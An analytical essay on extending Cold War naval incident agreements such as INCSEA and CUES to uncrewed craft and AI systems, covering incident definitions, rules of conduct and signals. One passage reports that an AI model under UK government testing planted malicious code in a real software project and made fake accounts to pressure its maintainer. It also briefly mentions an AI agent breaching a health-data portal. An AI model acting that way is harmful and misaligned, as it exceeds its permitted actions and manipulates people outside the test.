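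INCSEA would have been a poor tool for this dispute anyway. The two sides understood each other, as the radio warning shows, but disagreed about the law. Soviet rules allowed foreign warships innocent passage only along certain lanes, and there were none in the Black Sea.

The two governments settled the question of innocent passage separately, in a joint statement that US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze issued on 23 September 1989. Under the statement, which the Naval War College prints in full, warships need neither permission nor advance notice for innocent passage, and they keep the right where the coastal state has not designated sea lanes. A coastal state that doubts whether a passage is innocent must tell the ship why and give it a short time to explain itself or change its conduct. If a warship breaks the rules and ignores a request to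 comply, the coastal state may order it to leave.

The dispute later recurred in a different form. A Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Controversial Innocent Passages in the Black Sea, 1982* (2022), compares the American voyages with those of two British warships, the *Dragon* in 2020 and the *Defender* in 2021. Russia had annexed Crimea by then, but Britain regards it as Ukrainian, so the two countries also disagreed about whose waters the ships were in.

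Limiting INCSEA by place kept a dispute over sovereignty away from the naval officers who ran the agreement, but it left ships without protection where governments were most likely to use force. A similar limit would be of little use in an AI agreement. Uncrewed boats and aircraft meet in international waters and airspace, but every computer network is on some country's territory. A rule that covered only events outside national borders would leave out nearly every AI incident that did not involve a vehicle.

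### The Black Sea in 2023: the right waters, the wrong aircraft

On 14 March 2023, in international airspace over the Black Sea, a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American Air Force drone, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone was lost. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024), a retired American submarine officer, argues that the Russian pilot's actions would have violated INCSEA if the American aircraft had carried a crew. He finds the same gap in two newer texts. The definitions in the 2014 US–China memorandum appear to exclude uncrewed warships, and CUES also excludes them.

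One argument for leaving the gap open is that drones may give governments a safer way to show anger in a crisis. Shugart points out that losing a machine stirs less emotion than losing people, so a government could attack a drone and its rival could more easily let the matter pass. If so, rules that protect drones might lead governments to attack crewed ships instead.

Even if the agreement covered drones, a government that wanted the outlet could still use it, which weakens the argument against covering them. Shugart concedes that confidence-building measures do not stop a government that has decided to escalate. Covering drones would mainly help when a collision was an accident, or when the drone's owner could not tell whether it was. Shugart favours covering them, either by adding uncrewed craft to the existing agreements or, if China will not agree, by having the United States declare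 that it will treat them as covered.

Remote pilots were flying the drone in 2023, so an agreement on "autonomous systems" would not have covered it, just as INCSEA did not. "Uncrewed" is the safer term for vehicles, because whether a vehicle has a crew aboard does not depend on software that the other side cannot inspect. How crews should behave around such craft is a separate question from whether the agreement covers them.

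### What the 2023 workshop left open

When AI is not part of a vehicle, there is no object like a ship or an aircraft that both sides can point to. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop about what governments and companies could usefully tell each other. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss how foundation models might cause trouble between states.

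One proposal for sharing incidents was a database of international security incidents caused by AI models. Public databases of AI incidents already existed, but they consisted mostly of press investigations. One entry was about a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon.

The participants could not say which model behaviours and which misuses should count as incidents. They also did not settle why a company or government would join a sharing agreement, or how members could ensure that reports were accurate without exposing trade secrets and users' private data. They suggested one possible distinction, between dangerous new capabilities, such as designing a biochemical agent, and large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign.

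Neither capabilities nor misuse looks much like a naval incident. A company discovers a capability in its own product, perhaps months before anything happens. The capability resembles a new type of torpedo more than a collision, and INCSEA did not require either navy to disclose its torpedoes. Misuse is an event, but somebody usually intends it. INCSEA was created because of accidents that neither government wanted, and such accidents fit poorly into either group.

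Shoker and colleagues also left out cyber risks, arguing that international lawyers, NATO and the United Nations were already working on them and that the subject deserved its own forum. That was reasonable in 2023, when the models mostly produced text and pictures. The exclusion is much harder to defend now that AI agents act on other people's computers, because it would leave out most of the hard cases of 2026.

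### Three possible definitions

A drafter could define an incident as any event involving one side's AI-enabled or uncrewed system, much as INCSEA listed the ships and aircraft it covered. But a model's part in a decision is often harder to see than a ship. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Shoker and colleagues, the cruiser's combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected the error, but the crew kept to the first identification. They also mention a Turkish-made drone in Libya that a UN report described in 2021 as an autonomous weapon in use, a description that caused considerable controversy. If outsiders cannot agree whether the machine or its operators made the decision, the owner can deny that an AI incident took place. Shugart thinks agreements between distrustful rivals work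 best when they cover things each side can verify, and the presence of AI often cannot be verified.

The second option is to define an incident by harm, counting any event that kills or injures people, destroys property or stops an essential service. The victim can usually see the harm, and nobody has to prove how the software worked. But this definition excludes near misses, which industries such as aviation report to one another because nobody has been hurt yet. INCSEA let navies raise mock attacks that had done no harm, and it would have been far weaker otherwise.

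The third is to ask whether the other government could reasonably mistake the event for a deliberate hostile act. This comes closest to INCSEA's purpose. It also fits a 2021 proposal by the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for an agreement on military autonomous systems. One of its aims, as quoted by Shoker and colleagues, was to reduce "ambiguity about the extent of human intention" behind what such systems do.

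The Vienna Document, an older set of military transparency rules for European and North American states, already works on a similar principle. A government worried by another's unusual troop movements can ask for an explanation and should receive one within 48 hours. Raynova notes that the procedure does not deal specifically with incidents. A government needs only a concern to use it, so it can ask before anyone knows whether something has gone wrong.

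### Four cases

The three definitions give different results when applied to actual events. In the test below, "harm" means death, injury, or serious damage or disruption, and the agreement is assumed to bind every country in the examples.

The first case is a collision at sea between two uncrewed vessels from rival navies that damages both hulls but hurts nobody. A definition by system covers it if the text uses the word "uncrewed". A definition by harm covers it only if the drafters count lost equipment, and losses involving small boats may fall below the monetary threshold they choose. The risk of misreading is clear, because neither navy can tell whether the other's vessel turned because of an officer's order or a software fault.

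The second case is a safety test that reached the outside world. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) adds that the model had internet access and that its cyber safeguards were off.

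A definition based on harm would not cover this event. But a foreign government that traced the fake accounts to an agency of the British state would have had some reason to suspect an intelligence operation, although no British official had ordered one. Planting bad code in shared software is a known way to break into the computers of everyone who uses it, and intelligence services have used the method.

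The case also shows that an AI system, unlike a warship, does not clearly belong to one country. An American company built the model, a British agency ran it, and the software's users could be anywhere. The OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June raises the same difficulty. It seems most sensible to make the country whose agency or company ran the system responsible for reporting, because the operator has the records and can stop the activity. Even under that rule, an agreement between only Washington and Beijing would not have obliged Britain to report anything.

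The third case is attacks by criminals. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first sixteen days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). Many of these attacks probably involved AI.

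If even half of them did, a definition by system would have produced about 26 reports a day from Japan alone. It would also leave unclear whose system was involved in each incident. A criminal can use a Chinese open model to attack an American hospital without either government operating the model. A definition by harm would require reports only of attacks that closed hospitals or cut off power. There would be fewer of these, but most would still be matters for the police. The third definition is narrower still. It would cover an attack on a power grid that seemed to come from the rival's territory, where the victim might suspect the rival's government, but not the theft of a shop's customer records.

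The last case had no known attacker. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The US government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026). AI played at most an indirect part. Organisations were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found in their software, and the director of national intelligence blamed such fixes for the NSA outage.

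A definition based on the system involved should exclude these outages. Extending it to any event to which AI had contributed would bring in a large share of ordinary computer failures. The outages certainly caused harm, but a duty to report harm would have required the United States to tell its rival about breakdowns in its own agencies, which no American government would accept. The useful message would have come from Beijing. While the cause was unknown, an American official might have wanted to ask whether Beijing knew anything, and Beijing might have wanted to deny involvement before anyone asked, which would have proved little but given officials a claim to check.

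| Case | Defined by the system | Defined by the harm | Defined by the risk of misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two uncrewed vessels collide | Covered, if the text says "uncrewed" | Missed, unless lost equipment counts | Covered |
| UK institute's test, July 2026 | Covered | Missed | Covered, if a foreign government could notice it |
| Criminals using AI agents | Covered, in numbers that would flood the channel | Serious attacks covered | Covered only where a government looks responsible |
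| Outages of November 2026 | Missed | Covered, including failures unrelated to AI | Covered until investigators rule out an attack |

### Choosing a definition and a threshold

Of the three, the risk of misreading is the best basis for an agreement between rivals. It covers the uncrewed collision and the British test, which a definition based on harm can miss, and it leaves most crime to the police. It excludes dangers that no foreigner can see, including the new capabilities that the workshop wanted companies to share. Those may well deserve a separate exchange, but a discovery inside a laboratory is not an encounter between two states, and governments will guard it much more closely than news of a collision.

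Its main weakness is that an official has to judge what the other side might think, and the two sides may see the same event differently. Shugart expects such a disagreement over any collision in the Taiwan Strait, which Beijing may treat as its own air or sea space and Washington treats as international. A government could also exploit the vagueness by demanding explanations for everything or by insisting that no reasonable person would have been alarmed.

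INCSEA had the same problem with "other incidents at sea", but the agreement was workable because the rest of the text named particular acts. An AI agreement could likewise list a few events that always count, whatever anyone believed about them: a collision involving an uncrewed military craft, the loss of control over an armed one, and any unauthorised entry by one side's AI system into the other's government networks or essential services. The broader test would then apply only to unforeseen events. For crime, the drafters could copy the 1989 clause on network interference, so that the victim raises the matter and the other government must act only if it finds the source among its own activities. They would still need to answer Pedrozo's objection, because a government could use nominally private hackers as China used trawlers. The text would have to cover groups acting on a government's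 instructions, although the connection would be difficult to prove.

Even with a good definition of an incident, someone must decide which encounters meet it. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (March 2022) told commanders that they were reporting too few incidents with Russian forces. One cause was that crews were already filing another kind of report on these encounters, with its own criteria. An encounter that was "safe and professional" by those criteria could still violate INCSEA, and crews might not file the other report at all for a mock attack from beyond visual range. The message ordered commands to check each reported encounter separately against the agreement and, when in doubt, to report it as a violation. Staff at naval headquarters would then evaluate it before the yearly meeting with the Russians.

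This arrangement uses a low threshold for reports within the navy and a higher one for reports between the two countries. It would suit AI well. Companies and agencies could apply a low threshold when reporting to their own government, which would pass on only events its rival might misread. That would keep most of the criminal cases out of the channel between governments, and a company's engineers would not have to judge what would alarm a foreign ministry.

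The U.S. Navy also said it wanted more reports because an incomplete record weakened the American position at the annual talks. Each side in an AI agreement will likewise be tempted to collect reports of the other's incidents and play down its own. The navies could order their captains to report, but a government that wants to filter AI incidents must first make private companies tell it about them.

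## Writing rules of conduct for encounters between crewed and uncrewed forces

Once two rivals have agreed which encounters to cover, they have to write down what ships and aircraft may do during them. INCSEA could do this in a few short clauses because its readers were experienced officers who could fill in the rest from their knowledge of good seamanship. A rule for an uncrewed boat also has to make sense to a programmer, who must turn it into instructions months before any encounter.

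### What each INCSEA rule was meant to stop

The basic duty, as Raynova quotes it, is "remaining well clear to avoid risk of collision" with the other side's ships. The rule was a response to the close passes and shouldering of the 1960s, such as the fourteen approaches to the *Walker* in a single morning. Ordinary collision rules specify which of two ships must give way, but a captain who wants a near miss can exploit them by placing his ship where the other one has to turn. INCSEA requires him to keep his distance unless the collision rules oblige him to hold his course.

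Warships often sail in formation, with escorts spread around a carrier, and they change position by turning together. A foreign ship in the middle makes these turns dangerous. Under INCSEA, ships near the other side's formation must not hinder these movements. They must also leave room for ships launching aircraft or refuelling at sea. Ships in formation, in turn, must avoid manoeuvring in busy waters where an international scheme separates traffic into lanes.

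The surveillance rule dealt with the disguised Soviet trawlers. A ship may follow another at a safe distance but must not "embarrass" it, a nautical term for hampering its movements.

To prevent mock attacks, the agreement bars ships from aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or launching objects towards them. It also bars them from shining searchlights at a ship's bridge, because at night a strong light dazzles the officers who are steering while the two ships are close enough to collide.

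Pilots must use the "greatest caution and prudence" when they approach the other side's aircraft or ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. Aircraft making low passes in the 1960s posed the same dangers as ships making mock attacks, but at several times the speed.

None of these rules specifies a distance. Some name an act that anyone can recognise, such as aiming a gun, while others set a standard, such as staying "well clear", that the captain or pilot has to interpret.

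### The dispute over fixed distances

The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed distances but gave way in 1972 when promised a later discussion. Russia was still asking for them 45 years later. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, a former Black Sea Fleet commander who chaired the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained that INCSEA did not specify "the distance of approach, nor the distance of departure" (quoted by Moss for the U.S. Naval Institute). The following year a Russian deputy foreign minister named INCSEA as an agreement the two countries could refresh. The US Navy still opposed fixed distances and insisted on the international rules of the road.

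American interest in surveillance probably explains much of this resistance. Under a minimum-distance rule, a captain could drive off a ship that is watching him by steering towards it, because the watcher would have to retreat or break the rule. A single distance is also poorly suited to the variety of encounters at sea. Half a mile may be ample between two destroyers in calm weather but far too little ahead of a carrier about to turn into the wind.

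Relying on the captain's judgement let the two governments reach an agreement after two rounds of talks, and it gave captains a rule that applied in situations nobody had foreseen. But it left the navies without a shared test for a violation. In February 2017, a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the American destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. At that speed, an aircraft covers 200 yards in less than a second. The American crew could call this reckless and the pilot could call it skilful, and the agreement gives no way to decide who is right.

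Moss argues that fixed distances may now be warranted, at least for aircraft. Ships and aircraft can now watch each other from farther away, radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure, and cameras can record a violation. He also thinks a fixed distance would help captains judge whether a fast, low pass shows hostile intent.

A numerical distance limit would make violations easier to prove. In November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft, or within five feet according to some reports, and either distance would have violated any plausible limit. But the pilots who made these passes evidently meant to come close, so a limit might not have deterred them. It could also add to the danger if a captain treated any aircraft that crossed it as an attacker.

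Britain and Russia found a compromise in May 2021, when they signed amendments to their own 1986 agreement. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol of Amendments to the Agreement* (2021) requires the two countries' ships to contact each other when they come within two nautical miles by day, or three at night or in poor visibility. Ships may still come closer. The amendments also ban deliberate jamming and harmful use of lasers, and they delete the word "manned" from the agreement's opening article, apparently to cover drones. They had not taken effect when Britain published them in June 2021, but they show that Russian negotiators would accept a set distance for making contact instead of a minimum separation.

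### Proposals for autonomous forces

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The agreement would set rules for how autonomous military systems behave near other countries' forces, mainly at sea and in the air. The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons instead address which of these weapons states may have and use at all.

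Besides INCSEA, Horowitz and Scharre draw on maritime prize law, which European states developed from the twelfth century onwards. Warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade) were out of their governments' reach for long periods. States therefore agreed in advance which ships could be attacked, how ships should identify themselves, and how to treat captured cargo and crews. Autonomous craft will also operate for long periods without anyone to consult.

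The proposal is easier to verify than most arms control, provided that the drafters write its rules in terms of what the other side can observe. Anyone nearby can see how a drone behaves, even though an inspector cannot see from outside how its software works.

Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules are self-enforcing, because a side that breaks them harms itself. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. For autonomous craft, they suggest a "shoot-second" posture, in which a craft fires only if fired on. A country could declare this policy on its own, and if its rivals did the same, none of their craft would fire first.

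Waiting for the other side to fire first suits uncrewed craft better than crewed ones, because a navy that waits risks only the boat and not a crew. But a rival has to take the promise to wait on trust. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a later report by Shugart, lists an uncrewed craft's instructions for responding to attack among the things that outsiders cannot readily verify. It also notes that a rival may provoke such a craft to learn how it reacts. Firing missiles first gives a large advantage in modern naval warfare, so a government that expected war might abandon the policy without announcing it.

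A rule of conduct can fail when it no longer suits the technology, as prize law did with submarines. It required a warship to stop a merchant ship before sinking it, but a submarine that surfaced to do so was easy to destroy. In the First World War, the incentive to break the rule was too strong, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A rule that made autonomous craft easy to destroy would probably fail in the same way.

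*Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn 2023) called for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement with more emphasis on what happens after an accident. Older military systems are designed for a person to make the decision on the spot or at least in real time. When no person does, it is unclear who is accountable, and the governments involved have no established procedure for what to do next. Kahn wants them to agree on basic guidelines and a way to step back from a confrontation while military AI is still new enough to shape.

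The 2024 report is more detailed than either. It covers all uncrewed craft, and Shugart sorted possible subjects for rules by whether the other side could check them. Position, speed, lights and day-to-day behaviour can be checked, as can the visible weapons on some craft. The degree of autonomy cannot, and neither can the number of craft in an area, because small ones are easy to hide.

Shugart also found that some existing rules protect people but not the machines that do the same job. Under the 2014 US–China memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at another vessel's bridge or lasers at its personnel. The memorandum has no rule against blinding an uncrewed vessel's cameras or jamming the link to its operator, although either could cause the kind of collision that the rule on lights was meant to prevent. It also forbids either side from boarding or salvaging the other's military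 vessels without consent. If its definitions exclude uncrewed warships, they lack this protection even though they are much easier to carry off.

CNAS recommends closing these gaps in stages. First, the United States would join allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines in declaring that they will apply the existing rules to their own uncrewed craft. It would then ask China for small amendments to the texts the two countries already share. Finally, a fuller agreement would commit each side to avoid blinding the other's sensors, keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft and warn the other when it lost control of one. During a period of tension, either side could also announce areas where uncrewed craft must be unarmed. Horowitz and Scharre had considered permanent exclusion zones but saw that governments would hesitate to accept them in disputed waters for fear of weakening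 their claims. Temporary zones that apply only to weapons avoid much of that problem.

At every stage, each side could suspend the rules for its uncrewed craft whenever it liked, except for the ban on nuclear weapons. This would make the agreement easier to sign, but each side would be most likely to suspend the rules in a crisis, when an accident would be most dangerous.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) presents a more modest version of the proposal, a forum in which countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Horowitz, who had worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon in the meantime, credits INCSEA with reducing the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly" and expects an agreement on autonomous systems to work best in peacetime. Such exchanges would be easier to negotiate than rules of conduct,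 but programmers could not learn from them how close a boat may come to another vessel.

### The CNAS and Hoover exercise

CNAS tested its draft measures at a workshop in Washington in 2023, shortly after the Pentagon announced a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the workshop from a participant's point of view. Founders Pledge had an interest in the results, because it had given CNAS $100,000 for the project and advised another fund that gave the same amount. Attendees included current and former American policymakers, serving and retired senior officers, diplomatic experts, academics and specialists from leading AI companies.

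Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran the exercise. In its scenario, set in 2030, China held live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both sides deployed large numbers of uncrewed craft. The participants split into groups. Each assumed that the two countries had adopted a different set of measures before the crisis, then worked out how the crisis might develop.

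The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China rejected them, or accepted and then broke them. In Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, Shugart gave three reasons. The rules would require little change from the United States, because it would probably program its craft that way anyway. A public declaration would put pressure on China and set the terms for later talks. Predictable American craft would also mean fewer accidents even if Chinese craft behaved badly, just as a careful driver has fewer crashes on a road with reckless ones.

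The comparison with driving leaves out drivers who want to force others off the road. If China knows that an American boat will always give way, it can use its own vessels to force the boat out of an area, much as Chinese civilian vessels blocked the *Impeccable* in 2009. The right to suspend the rules partly solves this problem. A better solution would be to declare the limits that prevent shooting, such as a ban on aiming weapons, and to say less about when a boat will turn aside.

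The exercise is also weak evidence about Chinese behaviour, since it was a single event and most participants appear to have been American experts. Its other result deserves more weight because it counted against the project. Shugart reports that the measures might not work in a full crisis, when both sides might want the outlet that drones provide. The case for adopting the rules alone therefore rests mainly on ordinary encounters before a crisis.

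Exercises on military AI have continued since, though not all of them have been about encounters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes an exercise on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, held in Washington in April 2025 with more than 60 participants.

### Two boats that nobody tested together

Suppose two rival navies each send an uncrewed patrol boat to the same stretch of international water. Each navy trained its software separately and tested it only against its own vessels. Boat A has instructions to approach within 500 metres of any unknown vessel and photograph it, while Boat B must stay 1,000 metres away from anything it cannot identify.

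1. Boat A detects Boat B three kilometres away and approaches at 20 knots.
2. At 1,000 metres, Boat B turns away and speeds up. Boat A's software classes the turn as evasion, and Boat A follows at 30 knots.
3. Boat B's software classes any vessel that follows it through several turns as a pursuer. It locks its fire-control radar, which tracks a target precisely enough to aim a weapon, onto Boat A.
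4. Boat A's software treats a radar lock as preparation for an attack and jams the radar.
5. Boat B's software treats jamming as a hostile act, and Boat B fires warning shots.
6. Boat A may shoot only if another vessel fires first. Its software does not distinguish warning shots from aimed ones, so it fires back and sinks Boat B.

All this could happen in less than ten minutes without either boat malfunctioning. Horowitz and Scharre warned of this kind of failure, in which a system follows its programming but does something its commander would not have wanted. A human captain on Boat A might have guessed at the second step that the other vessel was only trying to get more room.

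A few simple limits would have interrupted the sequence. If both navies had agreed on a minimum distance of 1,000 metres, Boat A would have stopped there and taken its photographs with a longer lens. If a faulty sensor had let it come closer, a ban on radar lock would have prevented the third step, and a ban on jamming would have prevented the fourth. The shoot-second rule did not help, because nobody had defined what counted as a shot. Having several limits matters more than choosing the perfect one, since any of them can fail.

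The same limits would help if Boat B were a frigate with 200 people aboard. CNAS considers meetings between crewed and uncrewed craft at least as likely as meetings between two uncrewed ones, and more dangerous because lives are at stake. The frigate's captain cannot ask Boat A what it intends, but if she knows it should stop 1,000 metres away, she has less reason to fire when it is 1,500 metres away.

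### Which rules can become limits

A programmer can express part of each INCSEA rule as a number or a ban, but another part depends on the situation.

| INCSEA rule | Possible limit in software | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Stay well clear | Minimum distance and maximum closing speed | When to break the limit to avoid a worse collision |
| Do not disrupt formations | Minimum distance from every ship in the group | Which ships belong to the group, and where it will turn next |
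| Watch from a safe distance | Minimum distance, and no crossing close ahead | Whether a position hampers the other ship |
| No simulated attacks | No radar lock, and no weapons pointed at the other craft | Whether an approach looks like an attack |
| No lights on the bridge | No searchlights, lasers or jamming aimed at the other craft | Whether normal use of radar or radio is causing harm |
| Caution in the air | Minimum distance and height near ships | What "prudence" requires in bad weather or crowded airspace |

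*COLREG*, a summary of the collision rules by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, quotes the rule that every vessel must keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to look or listen, though cameras and microphones may serve the purpose. Another rule requires a safe speed, which depends on visibility, traffic and the state of the sea.

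In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". The best models can now follow such broad instructions, so a drafter could in principle leave "prudence" to the software, but the other side cannot predict how the software will apply it. Two navies that share a tradition of seamanship have some idea of how each other's captains think, but they have no similar basis for predicting how a rival's model will behave. It is therefore safest to set fixed limits and let the software use broad judgement only to make a boat more careful than the rules require.

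This changes the old dispute over distances. A captain can obey an order to stay "well clear" without settling on a figure, but the programmer of a simple patrol boat has to choose one. If the governments do not agree on a distance, each navy will pick its own, and the two boats in the example show what can happen when the choices differ. The American objections to a fixed distance still apply to crewed ships, and a boat with a known limit is easier to force aside. A reasonable compromise would borrow from the British–Russian text. An uncrewed craft would have to slow down and alert its operator at an outer distance, then stop approaching at a much shorter one, which could be small enough to allow surveillance.

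### Whether software can be held to the rules

A navy can dismiss or prosecute a captain who steers recklessly, and other captains will take notice. The threat of punishment doesn't deter software, so an agreement that relies on each navy to discipline its own offenders may seem much weaker when nobody is aboard.

One reply is that a navy can change its software, so it does not need to deter it. A navy that finds a fault in its uncrewed boats can correct the whole fleet with an update, while the Soviet admirals who doubted their young officers' ship-handling would have needed years to train them better. Software also does not take risks to impress anyone or out of anger at a rival.

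But the shared code that makes this correction possible also puts any fault in every boat that runs it, whereas a reckless captain endangers only one ship. The navy may discover the fault only after an incident, and the update meant to fix it may introduce new errors. The other side cannot inspect the update and can only watch whether the boats behave differently over the next few months.

Programmers can correct the errors they know about, but an update cannot replace a person who recognises that the procedure itself is wrong. Horowitz recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 saw a warning of an American nuclear attack and reported it as a system fault. He was right about the fault, which nobody had found until then, and a nuclear war could have followed if he had trusted the machine.

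The larger weakness is that a government may not want to correct the behaviour. If Redden and Saunders are right that China used dangerous encounters as a tool, its pilots and crews had little reason to fear discipline. A government with the same aim could send aggressive settings to an entire uncrewed fleet overnight and blame the results on a software fault. A rival would find this excuse harder to disprove than a claim that a captain had been careless. In the captain's case, his navy would at least have to punish or protect him.

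The best protection is to keep a person responsible for each craft. The collision rules already place duties on a vessel's owner as well as its master and crew, so someone is responsible even when no one is aboard. An agreement could require each navy to assign a named officer to every uncrewed craft it sends near the other's forces, with the authority to recall it. If the craft then broke a limit, the other side could ask what that officer knew and did. A navy that repeatedly blamed its software would have to explain why the officer kept sending the craft out.

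## Agreeing on signals, markings and advance warnings

A captain can follow every rule of conduct and still alarm a rival who does not know what he will do next. For example, a carrier turning into the wind to launch aircraft may seem to threaten the ship shadowing it. Few American and Soviet officers could explain their intentions in the other's language, so the two navies adopted a short list of coded signals.

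### A vocabulary for two navies

The list supplements the International Code of Signals, which British officials first drafted in 1855 so that ships of different nations could exchange messages by flag. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *International Code of Signals* (2020) is the American edition. Earlier versions let a signaller build a sentence word by word. Since 1969, each signal has had a complete meaning, which the receiving officer looks up in his own language. For example, "HX 1" reports serious damage above the waterline, the kind both ships suffered in the second *Walker* collision.

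The general code is mainly for safety at sea, and the supplement adds 52 signals that warships need, most of them made up of two letters and a number.

| Signal | Meaning | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| MH 1 | Please do not cross ahead of me | Taking a sudden turn for aggression |
| PJ 3 | My steering has failed | Reading a swerve as shouldering |
| RT 8 | I shall approach your port side to a stated distance | Expecting a collision |
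| RU 2 | I shall begin a turn to port in a stated number of minutes | Turning into the same water |
| RU 8 | A submarine will surface within two miles of me within 30 minutes | Taking the submarine for an attacker |
| UY 1 | I am preparing to launch or recover aircraft on a stated course | Blocking a carrier by accident |
| UY 11 | I am testing my missile systems | Expecting a missile attack |

The signal RT 8 lets a captain announce how close he intends to come, and the other crew can watch whether he stops there. This partly makes up for the lack of a rule on distances.

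Ships send the signals by flag, by voice, or in Morse code with a lamp or hand flags. They first send YV 1, which means the groups that follow come from a special list. At the standard lamp speed of forty letters a minute, this prefix and a signal such as MH 1 take about ten seconds. The other ship replies with ZL 1, which means "received and understood", but only after the officers who need the message have understood it.

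The two navies can also practice exchanging signals, so crews can find out during a calm encounter whether the other side reads them correctly. A ship sends ZF 1 to propose a practice exchange and ZF 2 to end it. Both signals are later additions, as are YY 1, a request to talk on radio channel 16, and QG 5, a warning to a ship that it is inside a declared danger zone. A U.S. Navy instruction contained a version of the table in November 2008. The navy's planning staff revised the table in 2020, and the U.S. Navy's *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea Including Dangerous Military Activities* (2021) reissued it in April 2021.

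A signal does not prove a captain's intentions. A captain could hoist UY 11 while preparing to fire, or stay silent to frighten the other crew.

### Three to five days' notice

INCSEA also requires advance notice of dangerous activities, because a ship that learns of a missile exercise only when it sees the flags may already be in danger. According to the Federation of American Scientists, notice is required three to five days ahead "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions. The navies use the ordinary radio warnings to mariners, so merchant ships hear them too.

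A few days' notice gives ships time to change route and governments time to work out that the coming missile launches are an exercise. The rival also learns where to send a spy ship. Navies can accept this because they could hardly hide a large live-fire exercise anyway, and the notice does not have to reveal what they hope to learn from the exercise. On the day, they use signals such as UY 2, for missile exercises, to repeat the warning to any ship that missed the broadcast.

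### How CUES does it

CUES, the Pacific navies' voluntary code, relies more on speech and makes radio the preferred method of communication (*洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0*, 2019). Ships call each other on channel 16 and speak English unless they agree otherwise. A crew that cannot identify a ship addresses it as "unknown station" and adds details such as its position, course and speed.

CUES supplies stock phrases to limit misunderstandings. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Asia-Pacific navies sign agreement to improve communication* gives the example of "alpha", which means divers are in the water nearby. Under a draft described in gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*, navies would also fire green, yellow and red flares in different situations. American crews began training with the code within weeks of its adoption, according to the U.S. 7th Fleet's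 *7th Fleet Ships Emphasize CUES Training* (2014).

Speech is faster than flags and can deal with situations that no list of signals covers, but it favours fluent English speakers, and a tense voice on the radio can sound like a threat. CUES also leaves more to the captain, who may choose whether to exchange information about his position and intentions. It calls for warnings of dangerous activities without specifying how many days' notice to give.

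### What a signal must do when nobody is on board

A signal works only if the receiver can detect it. The crew of a submerged submarine cannot see flags, for example, so the Russian navy warns a submerged submarine in Russian waters with two series of three explosions. An uncrewed boat may have cameras that can detect a ship but cannot read its flags. Shugart points out that it may also lack a radio for the usual frequencies. CUES counts uncrewed aircraft as naval aircraft but provides no way to communicate with uncrewed systems.

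One solution is to relay the signal to a remote operator. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, argue that an operator using an uncrewed boat's sensors could reasonably serve as its look-out. They expect courts to hold that operator to the same standard as a sailor on the bridge, and to reject over-reliance on the equipment as an excuse. CNAS wants uncrewed craft to have published working frequencies, where feasible, so that crewed ships can contact them.

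If an autonomous boat has lost contact with its operator, its software must be able to read signals and have instructions for responding to them. The simplest way to do this is to keep the meanings of the existing signals and transmit them as short digital messages. A boat that received MH 1 would then look for a safe course that did not cross ahead of the sender.

When a crewed ship replies with ZL 1, a person has understood the message, but an automatic reply may show only that a computer has received it. Uncrewed boats should therefore have two replies, one meaning "my software has accepted this" and another meaning "my operator has read this". A frigate captain who received only the first would know not to expect human judgement.

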